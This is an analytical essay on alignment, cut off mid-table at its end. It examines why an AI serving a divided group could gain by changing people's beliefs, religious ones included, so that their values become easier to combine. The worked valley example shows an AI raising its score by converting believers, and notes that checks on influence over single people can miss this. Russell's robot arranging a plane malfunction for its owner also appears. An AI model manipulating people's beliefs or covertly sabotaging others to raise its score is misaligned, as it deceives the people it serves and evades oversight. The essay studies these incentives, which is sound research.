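# Incentives for an AI to change people's world models so that their values are easier to combine

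## Values that depend on what a person believes exists

An AI system that acts for many people has to combine what they want. What people want depends partly on what they think exists. For example, a family that believes its ancestors' spirits live in an old house will want things for that house that make no sense to the neighbours. If the system earns a better score when people are more satisfied, it can raise its score either by changing the world to suit them or by changing their beliefs so that they are easier to satisfy. Changing their beliefs for this purpose is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Most writing on the problem concerns one person whose preferences shift. A group whose members disagree about what exists presents a further difficulty, because the disagreement itself makes their values harder for the AI to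 combine.

A *world model* is a person's or an AI's working picture of what exists and how it behaves. A world model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things it contains, such as atoms, persons, spirits or souls. A *hidden variable*, which statisticians also call a latent variable, is something in the world model that the person or AI infers but never observes directly. For example, we infer another person's happiness from signs such as a smile, and we are sometimes wrong.

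### The pointers problem

Most of what people care about consists of hidden variables, which they infer rather than observe. Eyes and ears detect only light and vibration, from which people infer trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. *The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), builds its argument on this fact. It models a person as a textbook decision maker with a causal model of the world, who picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*X*) | *a*]. Here *X* stands for the variables in the person's world model, *u* for how much the person values each way those variables could turn out, and the expectation is taken over the person's own beliefs. Some of the variables in *u* never cross the person's mind, because choosing well requires only a sense of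 how *u* changes with the things their own actions affect. For example, someone can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

People also care about the real state of these things, rather than their own estimates of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is going on in an obscure country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar one without the genocide, although they would much prefer the second if they knew. If a few pictures do show mass graves, probably in news photographs, and the person ranks those worlds low, an AI that works from the person's estimates may learn that people want genocides kept out of the news, and end up managing what people see.

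The AI should aim at the real things people value, but some people value things that may not exist. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, there is no state of the world for the AI to bring about. Her value makes sense inside her world model but has no obvious meaning outside it. Wentworth calls talk of such values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

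The general question is which things, in the world or in another world model, correspond to the hidden variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. To the person, these variables feel like pointers to real objects, hence the name "pointers problem". Some of them do point to something real. "Tree" picks out a pattern that an alien with a very different world model could also recognise, since examining one tree helps to predict the next. The idea of a perpetual motion machine probably points to nothing. An AI that plans with the person's model therefore adopts the person's mistakes, while an AI that plans with its own, better model may find nothing that the person's values refer to. Wentworth describes this dilemma but does not solve it.

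He also writes as though ghosts probably do not exist. His argument doesn't need that assumption, and an AI should be slow to make it. Ghosts or God could exist even if an AI's world model has no variable for them. His own examples show that a world model can lack things that are real or possible. Premodern thinkers might have had no place in theirs for genetic engineering, and people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. He also remarks that accuracy usually means accuracy about sense data. An AI trained to predict its data gains nothing by including an entity that makes no difference to the data, so it would leave that entity out whether or not it existed. Some believers think souls or gods are entities of this kind. Others think souls or gods leave plenty of traces, which unbelievers explain badly. In both cases, the problem arises whenever a person's model contains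 a variable that the AI's model lacks, whichever of the two is right about the world.

### One AI and many people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an AI has to consider other people's preferences, even though serving a single owner might avoid disagreement. He imagines a loyal robot, Robbie, that attends only to the preferences of its owner, Harriet. When her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, Robbie arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that making Harriet legally liable for such tricks would only ensure that Robbie made them undetectable.

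Their wishes will conflict, and the AI then needs *aggregation*, which means combining many people's values into one ranking or score on which it can act. The utilitarian method adds up everyone's utility with equal weights. A vote, or a bargain in which some people hold a veto, would be other methods. Some method there must be, since almost any large action favours somebody's wishes over somebody else's, and a system without an explicit rule for doing so has an implicit one. (The best-known theorem in favour of adding utilities assumes that everyone starts from the same factual beliefs, which is exactly what people with different ontologies lack.)

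A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the AI does in each situation. A *reward* is the number that the AI's objective assigns to what happens at each step. The *time horizon* is the future period over which rewards count. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes reinforcement learning as learning the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The time horizon matters here because beliefs change slowly. A policy of weakening someone's conviction this month can have a higher expected sum of rewards than the alternatives only if next year's rewards count.

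### Russell's warning

In its simplest form, the risk is that a score for satisfied preferences rises both when the AI meets people's preferences and when it replaces them with others that it can meet more easily. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, treats "satisfy human preferences" as a sum over every utility function *u* that a person might hold, where each term has the AI maximise *u* if the person agrees to it. The AI then does best if the person agrees to whichever function it can push highest, whether or not the beliefs behind that function are true. Armstrong adds that rescaling the functions changes which of them is easiest to score highly on, so the values towards which the AI steers people can depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

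Russell's book contains two versions of the warning. The first concerns the algorithms that select content on social media, which designers typically build to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that an algorithm does this better by changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable than by showing people what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. The second version is more general. Russell writes that an intelligent machine would deliberately modify human preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy."

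The second version is more troubling because the incentive remains even when click-through, a poor proxy for what people want, is replaced with a better objective. The machine that Russell recommends has the realisation of human preferences as its only objective, and it would still benefit from making those preferences easier to satisfy. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences in this way as an open problem for his approach.

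Forbidding all influence would not work either. Russell points out that a useful household robot is likely to change what its owner wants simply by being there. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the point to most systems that people train and deploy, whatever the designers intend, and adds that leaving preference change out of the model does not prevent it. The warning therefore applies only to systems in which a policy scores well partly because it influences people.

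People disagreed about whether existing systems had already done this by 2019. Russell wrote that they had, and counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, which is a large effect to attribute to a click-through algorithm. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the original poster accepted the argument for a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubted that it applied to current ones. The poster thought any gain from making people more predictable would be too small to distinguish from noise, and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. One reply pointed to a Facebook experiment that used deep reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. That method can, at least in theory, favour policies that change users, though the commenter could not tell whether a simpler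 method without planning would have worked as well.

Later in the thread, participants discussed a good test, which is whether training would still select an algorithm that serves extreme political content if that content did not make anyone more predictable. One participant guessed that it would, because such content gets clicks straight away. If so, any change in the users is a by-product, and their later predictability does not explain the algorithm's behavior. The thread contained anecdotes but no study that settled the question.

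Researchers have since studied this concern directly. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a "Preference Science" and distinguished permissible preference change from manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. Its example is a recommender that serves ever shorter and more stimulating content until people lose patience with anything long. Both works mostly consider one person at a time.

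### What disagreement about existence adds

Wentworth's model shows why Russell's discussion of preferences also bears on religious belief. What a person asks for, tolerates or complains about depends on both *u* and their world model, so an AI that changes the world model changes the requests even if it leaves *u* alone. The woman who cares about ghosts may stop objecting to the demolition of a haunted house if she comes to believe it has no ghosts. Whether she has then lost a value or only its object is a separate question. One participant in the forum thread thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked which side a dispute over abortion would fall on.

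*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common proposal for handling false beliefs, in which the AI aims at what a person would prefer if they were better informed. This is clearly right for a driver who doesn't know that the bridge is out, but it can make matters worse on a contested question, where somebody has to decide what counts as informed. If the AI decides using its own world model, it drops the woman's concern for ghosts from the calculation before anyone has spoken to her. Persuading her afterwards only makes her stated wishes match a result the AI had already reached.

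Two of Russell's points together imply that an AI serving many people can gain by making them more alike, an incentive that is absent when it serves only one person. The first point is that differences between people make some problems harder. If everyone likes the sky blue, a robot in charge of the atmosphere can simply keep it blue, but if many people agitate for another colour, the robot has to think about compromises, such as an orange sky on the third Friday of each month. The second point is that machines gain by making preferences easier to satisfy. Russell makes this point in a separate discussion and does not connect it to the first.

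The sky example also shows that this incentive is more than the one-person incentive repeated many times. A machine that controls the atmosphere may be able to make the sky blue or orange equally easily, so no single person's preference is worth changing on its own. The difficulty comes entirely from having to satisfy both groups at once, and the AI could remove it by converting either group.

Disagreement about what exists is harder to settle than disagreement about colour. Two people who want the sky to be different colours can each have their choice on different days. But suppose half a village cares about the ghosts in an old house, and the other half doesn't believe in ghosts and wants a clinic on the site. A fair compromise would have to weigh the ghosts' happiness against the clinic, but only the believers' world model has a variable for the ghosts' happiness. If the AI's model has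 none either, it faces the pointers problem: before it can aggregate the villagers' values, it must find something in its own model to stand for what the believers care about. Any choice it makes will leave somebody with a complaint. It could put the clinic on a worse site at greater cost, or it could persuade the believers that the ghosts don't exist. It would then have nothing left to translate and could build the clinic on the cheapest site.

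The incentive does not always favour disbelief. If a short yearly ceremony would satisfy the people who believe in ghosts, while the others wanted something ruinously expensive on the same site, spreading the belief might make their values easier to combine. Agreement does not always help, either. Russell notes that people with identical preferences can still be impossible to satisfy together, as when everyone wants to be ruler of the universe. Two groups that both come to hold a grove sacred may fight over it harder than they did when only one of them cared about it.

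## Why different world models make values hard to combine

If the villagers with the haunted house differed only in what they wanted, economists would have a standard way to combine their wishes, based on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem relies on the *Pareto principle*, under which a group should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) states that if the members and the planner who chooses for them all maximise expected utility, the Pareto principle makes the planner a utilitarian, whose utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights.

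Harsanyi also assumes that people agree on probabilities. Suppose one villager would gain 10 from a clinic on the site of the house, and another would lose 40 if the demolition evicted a ghost. If both think there is a one in ten chance that the house is haunted, the expected loss is 4, and an AI that weights them equally builds the clinic. If both think the chance is one in two, the expected loss is 20, and the AI leaves the house standing. But if one is certain there is a ghost and the other is certain there is none, the AI has no agreed probability for calculating the expected loss.

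### When probabilities differ too

Two later results show that the AI cannot simply choose a probability for the group and then combine values as before. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that form the group's probabilities only from the members' probabilities, and its utilities only from their utilities. They also required the procedure to keep any probability on which everyone agrees, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Under these conditions, one person's probabilities must become the group's. Mongin (1995) required the group to maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities, as each member does, and to follow the Pareto principle when outcomes are uncertain. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) summarises Mongin's result as showing that only a dictatorship meets both requirements when people differ in both beliefs and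 tastes.

Suppose, for example, that the planner thinks rain tomorrow is 40% likely and one villager thinks it is 60% likely. She prefers tea to coffee, and nobody else cares what she drinks. She can have tea if it rains and coffee if it doesn't, or the other way round, and she picks tea if it rains. Since everyone else is indifferent, the Pareto principle says the planner should go along with her choice. But by the planner's own probabilities, the other arrangement is more likely to give her tea. The planner can go along with her choice only if it gives her utility no weight in its sum.

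The argument requires each person to have some pair of outcomes that matters only to them, which economists call preference diversity. Under this condition, everyone with a positive weight must share the planner's probabilities. If half the village holds one belief and half holds another, the planner can give weight to only one half. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) uses the same kind of pair to prove a more general result.

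Allowing vaguer beliefs helps only to a limited extent. Nakamura lets people and the planner treat some probabilities as more plausible than others and leave some options unranked. The planner still has to ignore somebody unless there is one probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible, and even a slight disagreement about which distribution that is can be enough to prevent this.

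This makes the theorem a poor measure of how hard a disagreement is to manage. A village split between 60% and 61% fails the condition just as badly as one split between belief and disbelief, although committees whose members differ by a percentage point work well enough. The theorem does show that any agreement on probabilities removes the conflict, even if the shared probabilities are inaccurate.

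### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

One response is to question the Pareto principle. In a 2004 article, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe two men who want to fight a duel. Each wants to win and believes he has at least an 85% chance of doing so. If they had similar beliefs, they would not fight. Under the Pareto principle, society should still prefer the duel, because both men do. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, in which people disagree about both facts and values, and the two disagreements cancel out.

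The economist Billot assigns a utility of 1 to winning the duel, −5 to losing and 0 to not fighting. Each man thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so he expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel and prefers it to not fighting. But whoever wins, the two men's utilities add up to −4. A planner who used a single probability for who wins and fixed weights for the men's utilities could prefer the duel only if one man had more than five sixths of the total weight.

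Spurious unanimity can arise in voting as well as in duels. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote to decide it by a two-thirds majority, because each side believes more than two thirds of the voters agree with it.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2001), an earlier working paper by Gilboa and his co-authors, proposes respecting unanimity only for choices that involve identical beliefs. This restores a version of Harsanyi's result, in which society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. In a village where half the people are certain of the ghost and half are certain there is none, the AI might then plan as though the odds were even. Nobody in the village thinks the odds are even, but the plan at least gives some weight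 to the believers' concern.

The restriction can discard agreements that look sound. Suppose the believers also want the house pulled down, because they think this would set the ghost free. Everyone now wants the same thing, but their unanimity does not count, because the believers' preference depends on there being a ghost and the others disagree that there is one. The later *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes counting a unanimous preference if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. This agreement would count, because if everyone believed in the ghost, the believers would want to free it and the others would still want their clinic. The agreement to duel would not, because no single probability would make both men want to fight.

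The restriction can also allow bad agreements. Suppose one person knows that horse 1 cannot win a three-horse race and another knows that horse 2 cannot. Each thinks the other two horses are equally likely to win, so they agree that horse 3 has a 50% chance, although their combined knowledge implies that it will win. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance", and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that multiplying people's probabilities instead of averaging them avoids it in a race like this. In the village, though, multiplying would give both possibilities a probability of zero, because for each one, somebody is certain it is false.

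### Weights that follow predictions

The AI could instead keep the Pareto principle and give up fixed weights. Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) takes this route for an AI that acts for several people over time. It defines a policy as Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer betting on the colour to splitting the cake. No robot that maximises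 a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can carry out this bet.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, at every step and for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, it picks the action that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(observations | actions) × E₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(observations | actions) × E₂[*u*₂].

Here P₁ is the probability that person 1's original beliefs gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given what it did. E₁[*u*₁] is the action's expected utility for person 1 under their world model, updated on those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the AI sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. A second, independent observation that favoured her as strongly would make it 81 times his. If everyone assigns the same probabilities, the P terms are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

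The cake bet is itself a case of spurious unanimity. Whatever the colour, the bet gives a total utility of 30, compared with 40 for splitting the cake. Alice prefers the bet only if red is more than two thirds likely, and Bob only if red is less than one third likely, so no single probability of red would make both prefer it. If the duel example is persuasive, it is also a reason to hesitate before letting an AI settle religious disagreements by the same method.

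Critch and Russell do not discuss hidden variables that predict nothing observable, but their formula implies that disagreeing only about such variables does not change people's relative weights. Suppose a woman believes in ghosts that leave no trace, and otherwise agrees with her neighbours. She and they give the same probability to everything the AI could observe, so her weight relative to theirs never changes. By contrast, a man who expects the ghosts to knock at night gains influence if the AI hears knocking and loses it if the nights are quiet.

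However, a person's weight depends on all their predictions and applies to everything they want. If the woman predicts the weather badly, she also loses influence over the ghosts' house, even though her mistakes about rain have nothing to do with ghosts.

The theorem assumes that people know one another's beliefs and have already changed their own as much as they wish to in response. Critch and Russell suggest first helping people share information, perhaps in exchange for adjustments to their weights. They leave for later work the fact that people normally keep living in the environment where the AI acts. So in their model, the AI has no way to change anyone's beliefs. If the AI's score instead depended on how satisfied people were from year to year, a disagreement that no evidence could settle would keep lowering that score for as long as people held their beliefs.

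### When people's variables differ

The theorems of Harsanyi and Mongin, and the remedies for spurious unanimity, all assume that everyone has the same list of possible states and outcomes, though people may assign different probabilities and utilities to them. This framework covers a neighbour who understands what a ghost is and gives ghosts a probability of zero, but not somebody whose world model has no variable for ghosts. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) develops a version of expected utility theory that distinguishes being unaware of an event from treating it as impossible, and shows that the difference can affect people's choices.

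Much religious disagreement is probably of the milder kind, since most unbelievers know roughly what believers claim. But believers and unbelievers may mean different things by "ghost", and the AI's own model may have no variable for either meaning.

One way to rebuild a common list is to pool what everyone is aware of. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), a planner does this and aims for an outcome that is efficient at every level of awareness. The model links richer descriptions to poorer ones that leave things out. This suits a villager who has never heard of a disease better than it suits two world models that divide the world up differently, where neither is a shortened version of the other. The planner may also communicate the pooled awareness to the participants, which means changing their world models to serve them.

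Critch and Russell's theorem still holds when people's world models use different variables. In their setup, each person has a separate set of states, and people need to share only the AI's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of time steps. The AI can use the believer's model to work out how an action affects the ghosts, even if its own model has no ghosts. This avoids the pointers problem, but the AI takes on the believer's mistakes. It also needs each person's world model to be complete enough to give a probability to every observation the AI might make, and real people's models aren't.

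The alternative is to translate a person's values into the AI's model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way for an AI that has replaced its own ontology to work out what its old goal now means. In the paper's example, an AI has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as it understood them before.

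De Blanc's method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the chance of each observation in each state. The method looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones, and a second map back, that minimize the total error when each model simulates the other. It measures this error by translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there, translating the result back and comparing it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the observations. The value of a new state is then the expected value of the old states to which φ assigns it.

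De Blanc tried this on an AI whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The AI thinks the corridor has four places and then learns that it has five. A simple search found several imperfect solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The AI's goal was still to stand at the right end, as one would hope. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and it assumes that the AI's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

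He did not apply the method to disagreements between people, but it can be extended to the haunted house. Suppose that in the believer's model the ghost is content while the house stands and miserable once it is gone. The AI's model contains only a standing house and a demolished one. The two models have the same structure, and the method ignores the states' names, so it matches "demolished" with "miserable ghost". The AI would then protect the house without having any idea of ghosts. But if the ghost's mood can also change with no visible sign, the AI has one state where the believer has two, and the best it can do is spread its probability over both. The AI would then have no reason to do anything she wanted done about those moods.

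*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two people who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and proves exactly when translation is guaranteed. Each person's variable must account for all the dependence between two parts of what they observe. One person's variable is then guaranteed to have a translation, whatever variable the other person uses, only if its value can also be worked out from either part alone. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions, because it explains what separate regions have in common and can be measured in any large enough region. The mood of a ghost that leaves no traces fails the second condition, because no observation reveals it. Someone who doesn't believe in the ghost may therefore make all the same predictions as someone who does, yet have nothing in their model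 that corresponds to its mood.

Some researchers don't think people need a single shared world model. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026), a broad theoretical proposal, argues that an AI should translate between people's models and make clear what each translation loses, because people with different models notice different errors. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) takes a more practical approach. Its method lets people form several groups, each with its own agreement, and improved individual utilities on data from two surveys. But everyone scores the same alternatives against the same list of values, and groups can't carry out conflicting agreements about something they share, such as whether to keep or pull down a village's only house.

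### Agreeing on what the question is about

Political scientists have some evidence that looking at an issue in the same way makes people's preferences easier to combine, even if they still want different things. The evidence is about majority voting rather than sums of utilities. Suppose a third of a group ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*, a third ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Majorities then prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, so every option loses to another.

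This cannot happen if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed along one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats or ties with every alternative. For example, people might come to see energy policy as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal at one end, wind at the other and gas in between.

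*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion moves people towards such a line. It used nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues in Texas, New Haven, Britain and Australia. In each poll, organisers interviewed a random sample of people, sent them balanced briefing materials, and brought them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to experts. The participants then answered the interview questions again. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line.

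Across the 13 issues, that share rose by 0.101 on average. The change depended heavily on how much public attention the issue had already received:

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change | Change among those who ended up knowing more | Change among those who ended up knowing less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
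| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The last two columns cover only the ten issues for which List and colleagues could measure knowledge. On all ten, the share rose more among participants who ended up knowing more, which suggests that people were not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. It tended to fall on the issues where people's rankings came closer to fitting on a single line.

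Only some of the polls had control groups, and the researchers could only roughly estimate statistical error. The weekend made no difference on average to the high-attention issues, which included the British monarchy and an Australian republic. Disputes over religion are probably more like those issues than like electricity planning in Texas. The polls also needed balanced briefings and moderators, and an AI with a stake in the result might not be balanced.

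Still, the findings suggest that an AI could make a group easier to serve without changing anyone's favourite option. It could teach the villagers to see the decision about the haunted house as a choice between old buildings and health care, and arrange the options on a scale from one to the other. Majority votes would then be less likely to form a cycle in which every option loses to some other option. But the believers' concern for the ghost would count only as a taste for old buildings, and they might come to describe it that way themselves.

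## When changing people's world models pays the AI

An AI that serves a divided group benefits from changing people's beliefs only if it gains more from the change than it loses by making it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these gains and losses can compare, and is not a published result.

A hundred people live in a valley where an AI manages the river. Sixty want a dam for electricity and irrigation. The other forty believe that spirits live in the river and that a dam would harm them. The AI can build the dam, leave the river alone, or build a low barrier that diverts some of the water. Each person's satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, and the AI's score each year is the sum.

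| Option | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 1.0 | 0 | 60 |
| No dam | 0.4 | 1.0 | 64 |
| Low barrier (compromise) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 66 |

With people as they are, the AI does best by building the barrier. But if the forty stopped believing in the spirits and came to want the dam as much as their neighbours do, the dam would score 100. Such a change in a person's world model is a *conversion* if an AI brings it about and it lasts, whether or not the new beliefs are true.

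Converting people takes effort that could have gone into the river, and it annoys some of them. Suppose the AI scores only 50 in any year it spends on this. Whether conversion pays then depends on how far ahead the AI looks and how long the forty take to change their minds:

| Years that count | Barrier throughout | One year of converting, then the dam | Three years of converting, then the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
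| 1 | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 132 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 198 | 250 | 150 |
| 4 | 264 | 350 | 250 |
| 5 | 330 | 450 | 350 |

Each year of converting scores 16 points less than the barrier, and each year afterwards scores 34 more. A conversion that takes *k* years therefore scores more in total than the barrier over any horizon longer than 50*k*/34 years, or roughly one and a half times *k*. In whole years, that means a horizon of at least two years for a one-year conversion and five for a three-year conversion. Even a ten-year conversion would score more than the barrier for an AI that looks 15 years ahead.

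The result is similar if the AI has no fixed horizon but gives each year less weight than the one before. The one-year conversion is better for the AI than the barrier if each year gets more than 0.32 times the weight of the previous one. For the three-year conversion the threshold is 0.68, so only a very short-sighted AI would stick with the barrier in either case.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a version of this with one person. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about her health, because this leaves her more satisfied than continued encouragement to eat better. The paper proves that, for a class of one-person cases, this kind of influence becomes the best policy once the time horizon is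 long enough. It notes that combining one person's preferences over time resembles combining the preferences of different people, but its formal model contains only one person, and the valley example extends the argument to a group.

As with the colour of the sky, the AI has this incentive only because it has to serve both sides. An AI that served only the forty would leave the river alone and score 40 out of 40, and one that served only the sixty would build the dam and score 60 out of 60, so neither would gain anything by changing people's beliefs.

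### Converting some of the believers

Converting seven of the forty believers is enough to change the AI's plans. Then 67 people want the dam and 33 oppose it, so the dam scores 67 and the barrier 66.7, and the AI builds the dam. The remaining 33 believers lose their compromise and go from 0.6 each to 0. Their own beliefs haven't changed, but they are worse off because seven of their neighbours changed their minds.

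The first seven conversions together raise the AI's best score by only 1 point, from 66 to 67. The other 33 raise it by 33 points. While the barrier is the best option, each conversion adds a tenth of a point, because the converted person now likes the barrier slightly better. Once the dam is the best option, each conversion adds a full point.

This makes the incentive easy to miss. An auditor who checked only what the AI would gain by influencing any one villager would find 0.1 a year, even though a campaign aimed at all forty would bring the AI 34 a year.

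### Other beliefs that would do as well

The AI could also leave the belief in spirits alone. Suppose the forty come to think that a yearly rite keeps the spirits content even with a dam in the river, and that holding the rite lowers the score by 1 point a year. The dam then scores 99. The villagers still disagree about what exists, but the disagreement no longer lowers the score much. The forty now have an *easily satisfied ontology*, a world model under which easily achieved outcomes satisfy their values.

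Getting people to accept a new rite may be easier than getting them to stop believing in the spirits. Someone who gives up the spirits may also have to give up festivals, stories and beliefs about where their grandparents went when they died, whereas someone who accepts a new rite can keep all of that. If the rite takes one year to catch on and disbelief takes three, an AI with any horizon from 2 to 100 years does better with the rite. The AI eventually scores one point a year more with disbelief, but it takes a very long time to make up for the slower start.

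The AI could instead convert the majority. If the sixty came to believe in the spirits, and to care about them as the forty do, leaving the river alone would score 100. The AI would have to convert sixty people rather than forty for the same gain, so each convert would add about 0.57 points a year instead of 0.85. It would still convert the sixty if belief were sufficiently easier to spread than disbelief, which might be the case if most of them grew up hearing about the spirits.

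All three routes score within a point of each other, although disbelief and universal belief would give the valley a common ontology and the rite would not. The routes can't all rest on true beliefs, since there either are spirits in the river or there aren't, and if there are, a rite may or may not console them. The calculation has no term for whether the beliefs are true. The choice between the routes depends on how long each takes and how much is lost along the way. True beliefs may often be easier to spread, because evidence helps, and then the AI would spread the truth. But an AI that argued the forty out of a false belief for this reason would argue them into another false belief if that were easier.

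### What the incentive needs

The valley has five features that together produce the incentive:

1. The score uses people's current evaluations. If the AI's score kept counting the forty's original view of the dam, the dam would still score 60 after their conversion, and the AI would have wasted its effort.
2. The AI can change those evaluations. An AI that only opens and closes sluices has few ways to do this. An AI that also answers the villagers' questions, teaches their children or selects their news has many.
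3. The change lasts, though it need not be permanent. If a one-year conversion wore off after a single year of the dam, the AI could alternate between 50 and 100. That averages 75, which still beats the barrier. A three-year conversion would have to hold for two years.
4. Disagreement costs the AI something. If engineers found a site for the dam where nobody believed there were spirits, and everyone was 95% satisfied with it, the AI could gain only 5 points a year from conversion. A one-year conversion would then pay only from a horizon of 11 years.
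5. The gain exceeds the cost within the AI's horizon. For example, the forty might stop believing in spirits but remain fond of the river, so that the dam satisfied them only half as much as it did their neighbours. The total would be 80 rather than 100, and a one-year conversion would pay from three years rather than two.

The incentive can also arise if the AI's score is the satisfaction of whoever is worst off, rather than everyone's satisfaction added up. The barrier then scores 0.6. The dam would score 1 if all forty people changed their minds, but it scores 0 while even one of them believes that it harms the spirits. The AI can therefore raise its score from 0.6 to 1 only when the last of the forty is converted, and that person could come under heavy pressure.

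The incentive disappears if the AI's score depends only on whether a majority approves. If sixty of a hundred people already want the dam, the AI builds it and gains nothing by changing the other forty people's minds. It has a reason to change their minds only if their dissatisfaction lowers its score, and that same penalty also gives it a reason to look for a compromise with them.

### An AI that serves what people really value

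One objection is that people want their values to be satisfied, not just to think that they are, as *The Pointers Problem* argues. If the forty want the spirits to be unharmed, telling them that the spirits are fine doesn't protect the spirits. So an AI that served their actual values, rather than their belief that those values are satisfied, would gain nothing by changing what they believe.

This reply works for many disagreements. Suppose the forty had opposed the dam because they thought it would kill the fish. Everyone's world model contains fish, and the AI can count them, so how well it serves the forty's concern for the fish depends on what happens to the fish, not on what the forty believe. If the dam would kill the fish, persuading people otherwise wouldn't save the fish or raise the AI's score. If the dam wouldn't kill the fish, the AI would already score well on that concern without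 changing anyone's mind.

The reply assumes that the AI can measure what people value independently of their beliefs about it, and that people will still value it after those beliefs change. Both assumptions normally hold for fish, but both may fail for spirits.

If the AI's own model has no spirits in it, the AI could use that model to measure the dam's effects, treat the dam as harmless and score 100 straight away. But it would then have overruled the forty from the start, as in the case of the woman who cared about ghosts. It could instead infer the spirits' state from the forty's world model, in which the dam harms the spirits only until the forty accept the rite. The AI would then gain by teaching them about the rite, even though it set out to serve the spirits rather than the forty's peace of mind. Critch and Russell's AI would avoid this because it keeps using the beliefs that people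 started with. The underlying difficulty, which *The Pointers Problem* acknowledges, is that we can say an AI has optimised for someone's estimate instead of the real thing only if the real thing exists.

The second assumption can fail even if the spirits are real. Suppose that, in the AI's world model, the spirits exist and the dam would hurt them badly. The AI would not gain by telling the forty that the dam is harmless, or by promoting a rite that doesn't work. But if it persuaded them that there are no spirits, they might stop caring about the spirits' welfare and sincerely want the dam. An AI that serves people's current values would then build it and score 100. The spirits would suffer, but this would not lower the score, because their welfare counts only through the people who care about it.

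So the reply rules out some ways of changing beliefs and not others. Two choices in the design of the score matter, namely whether it counts what people have or what they think they have, and whether it uses their original values or their current ones:

| | Original values | Current values |
|---|---|---|
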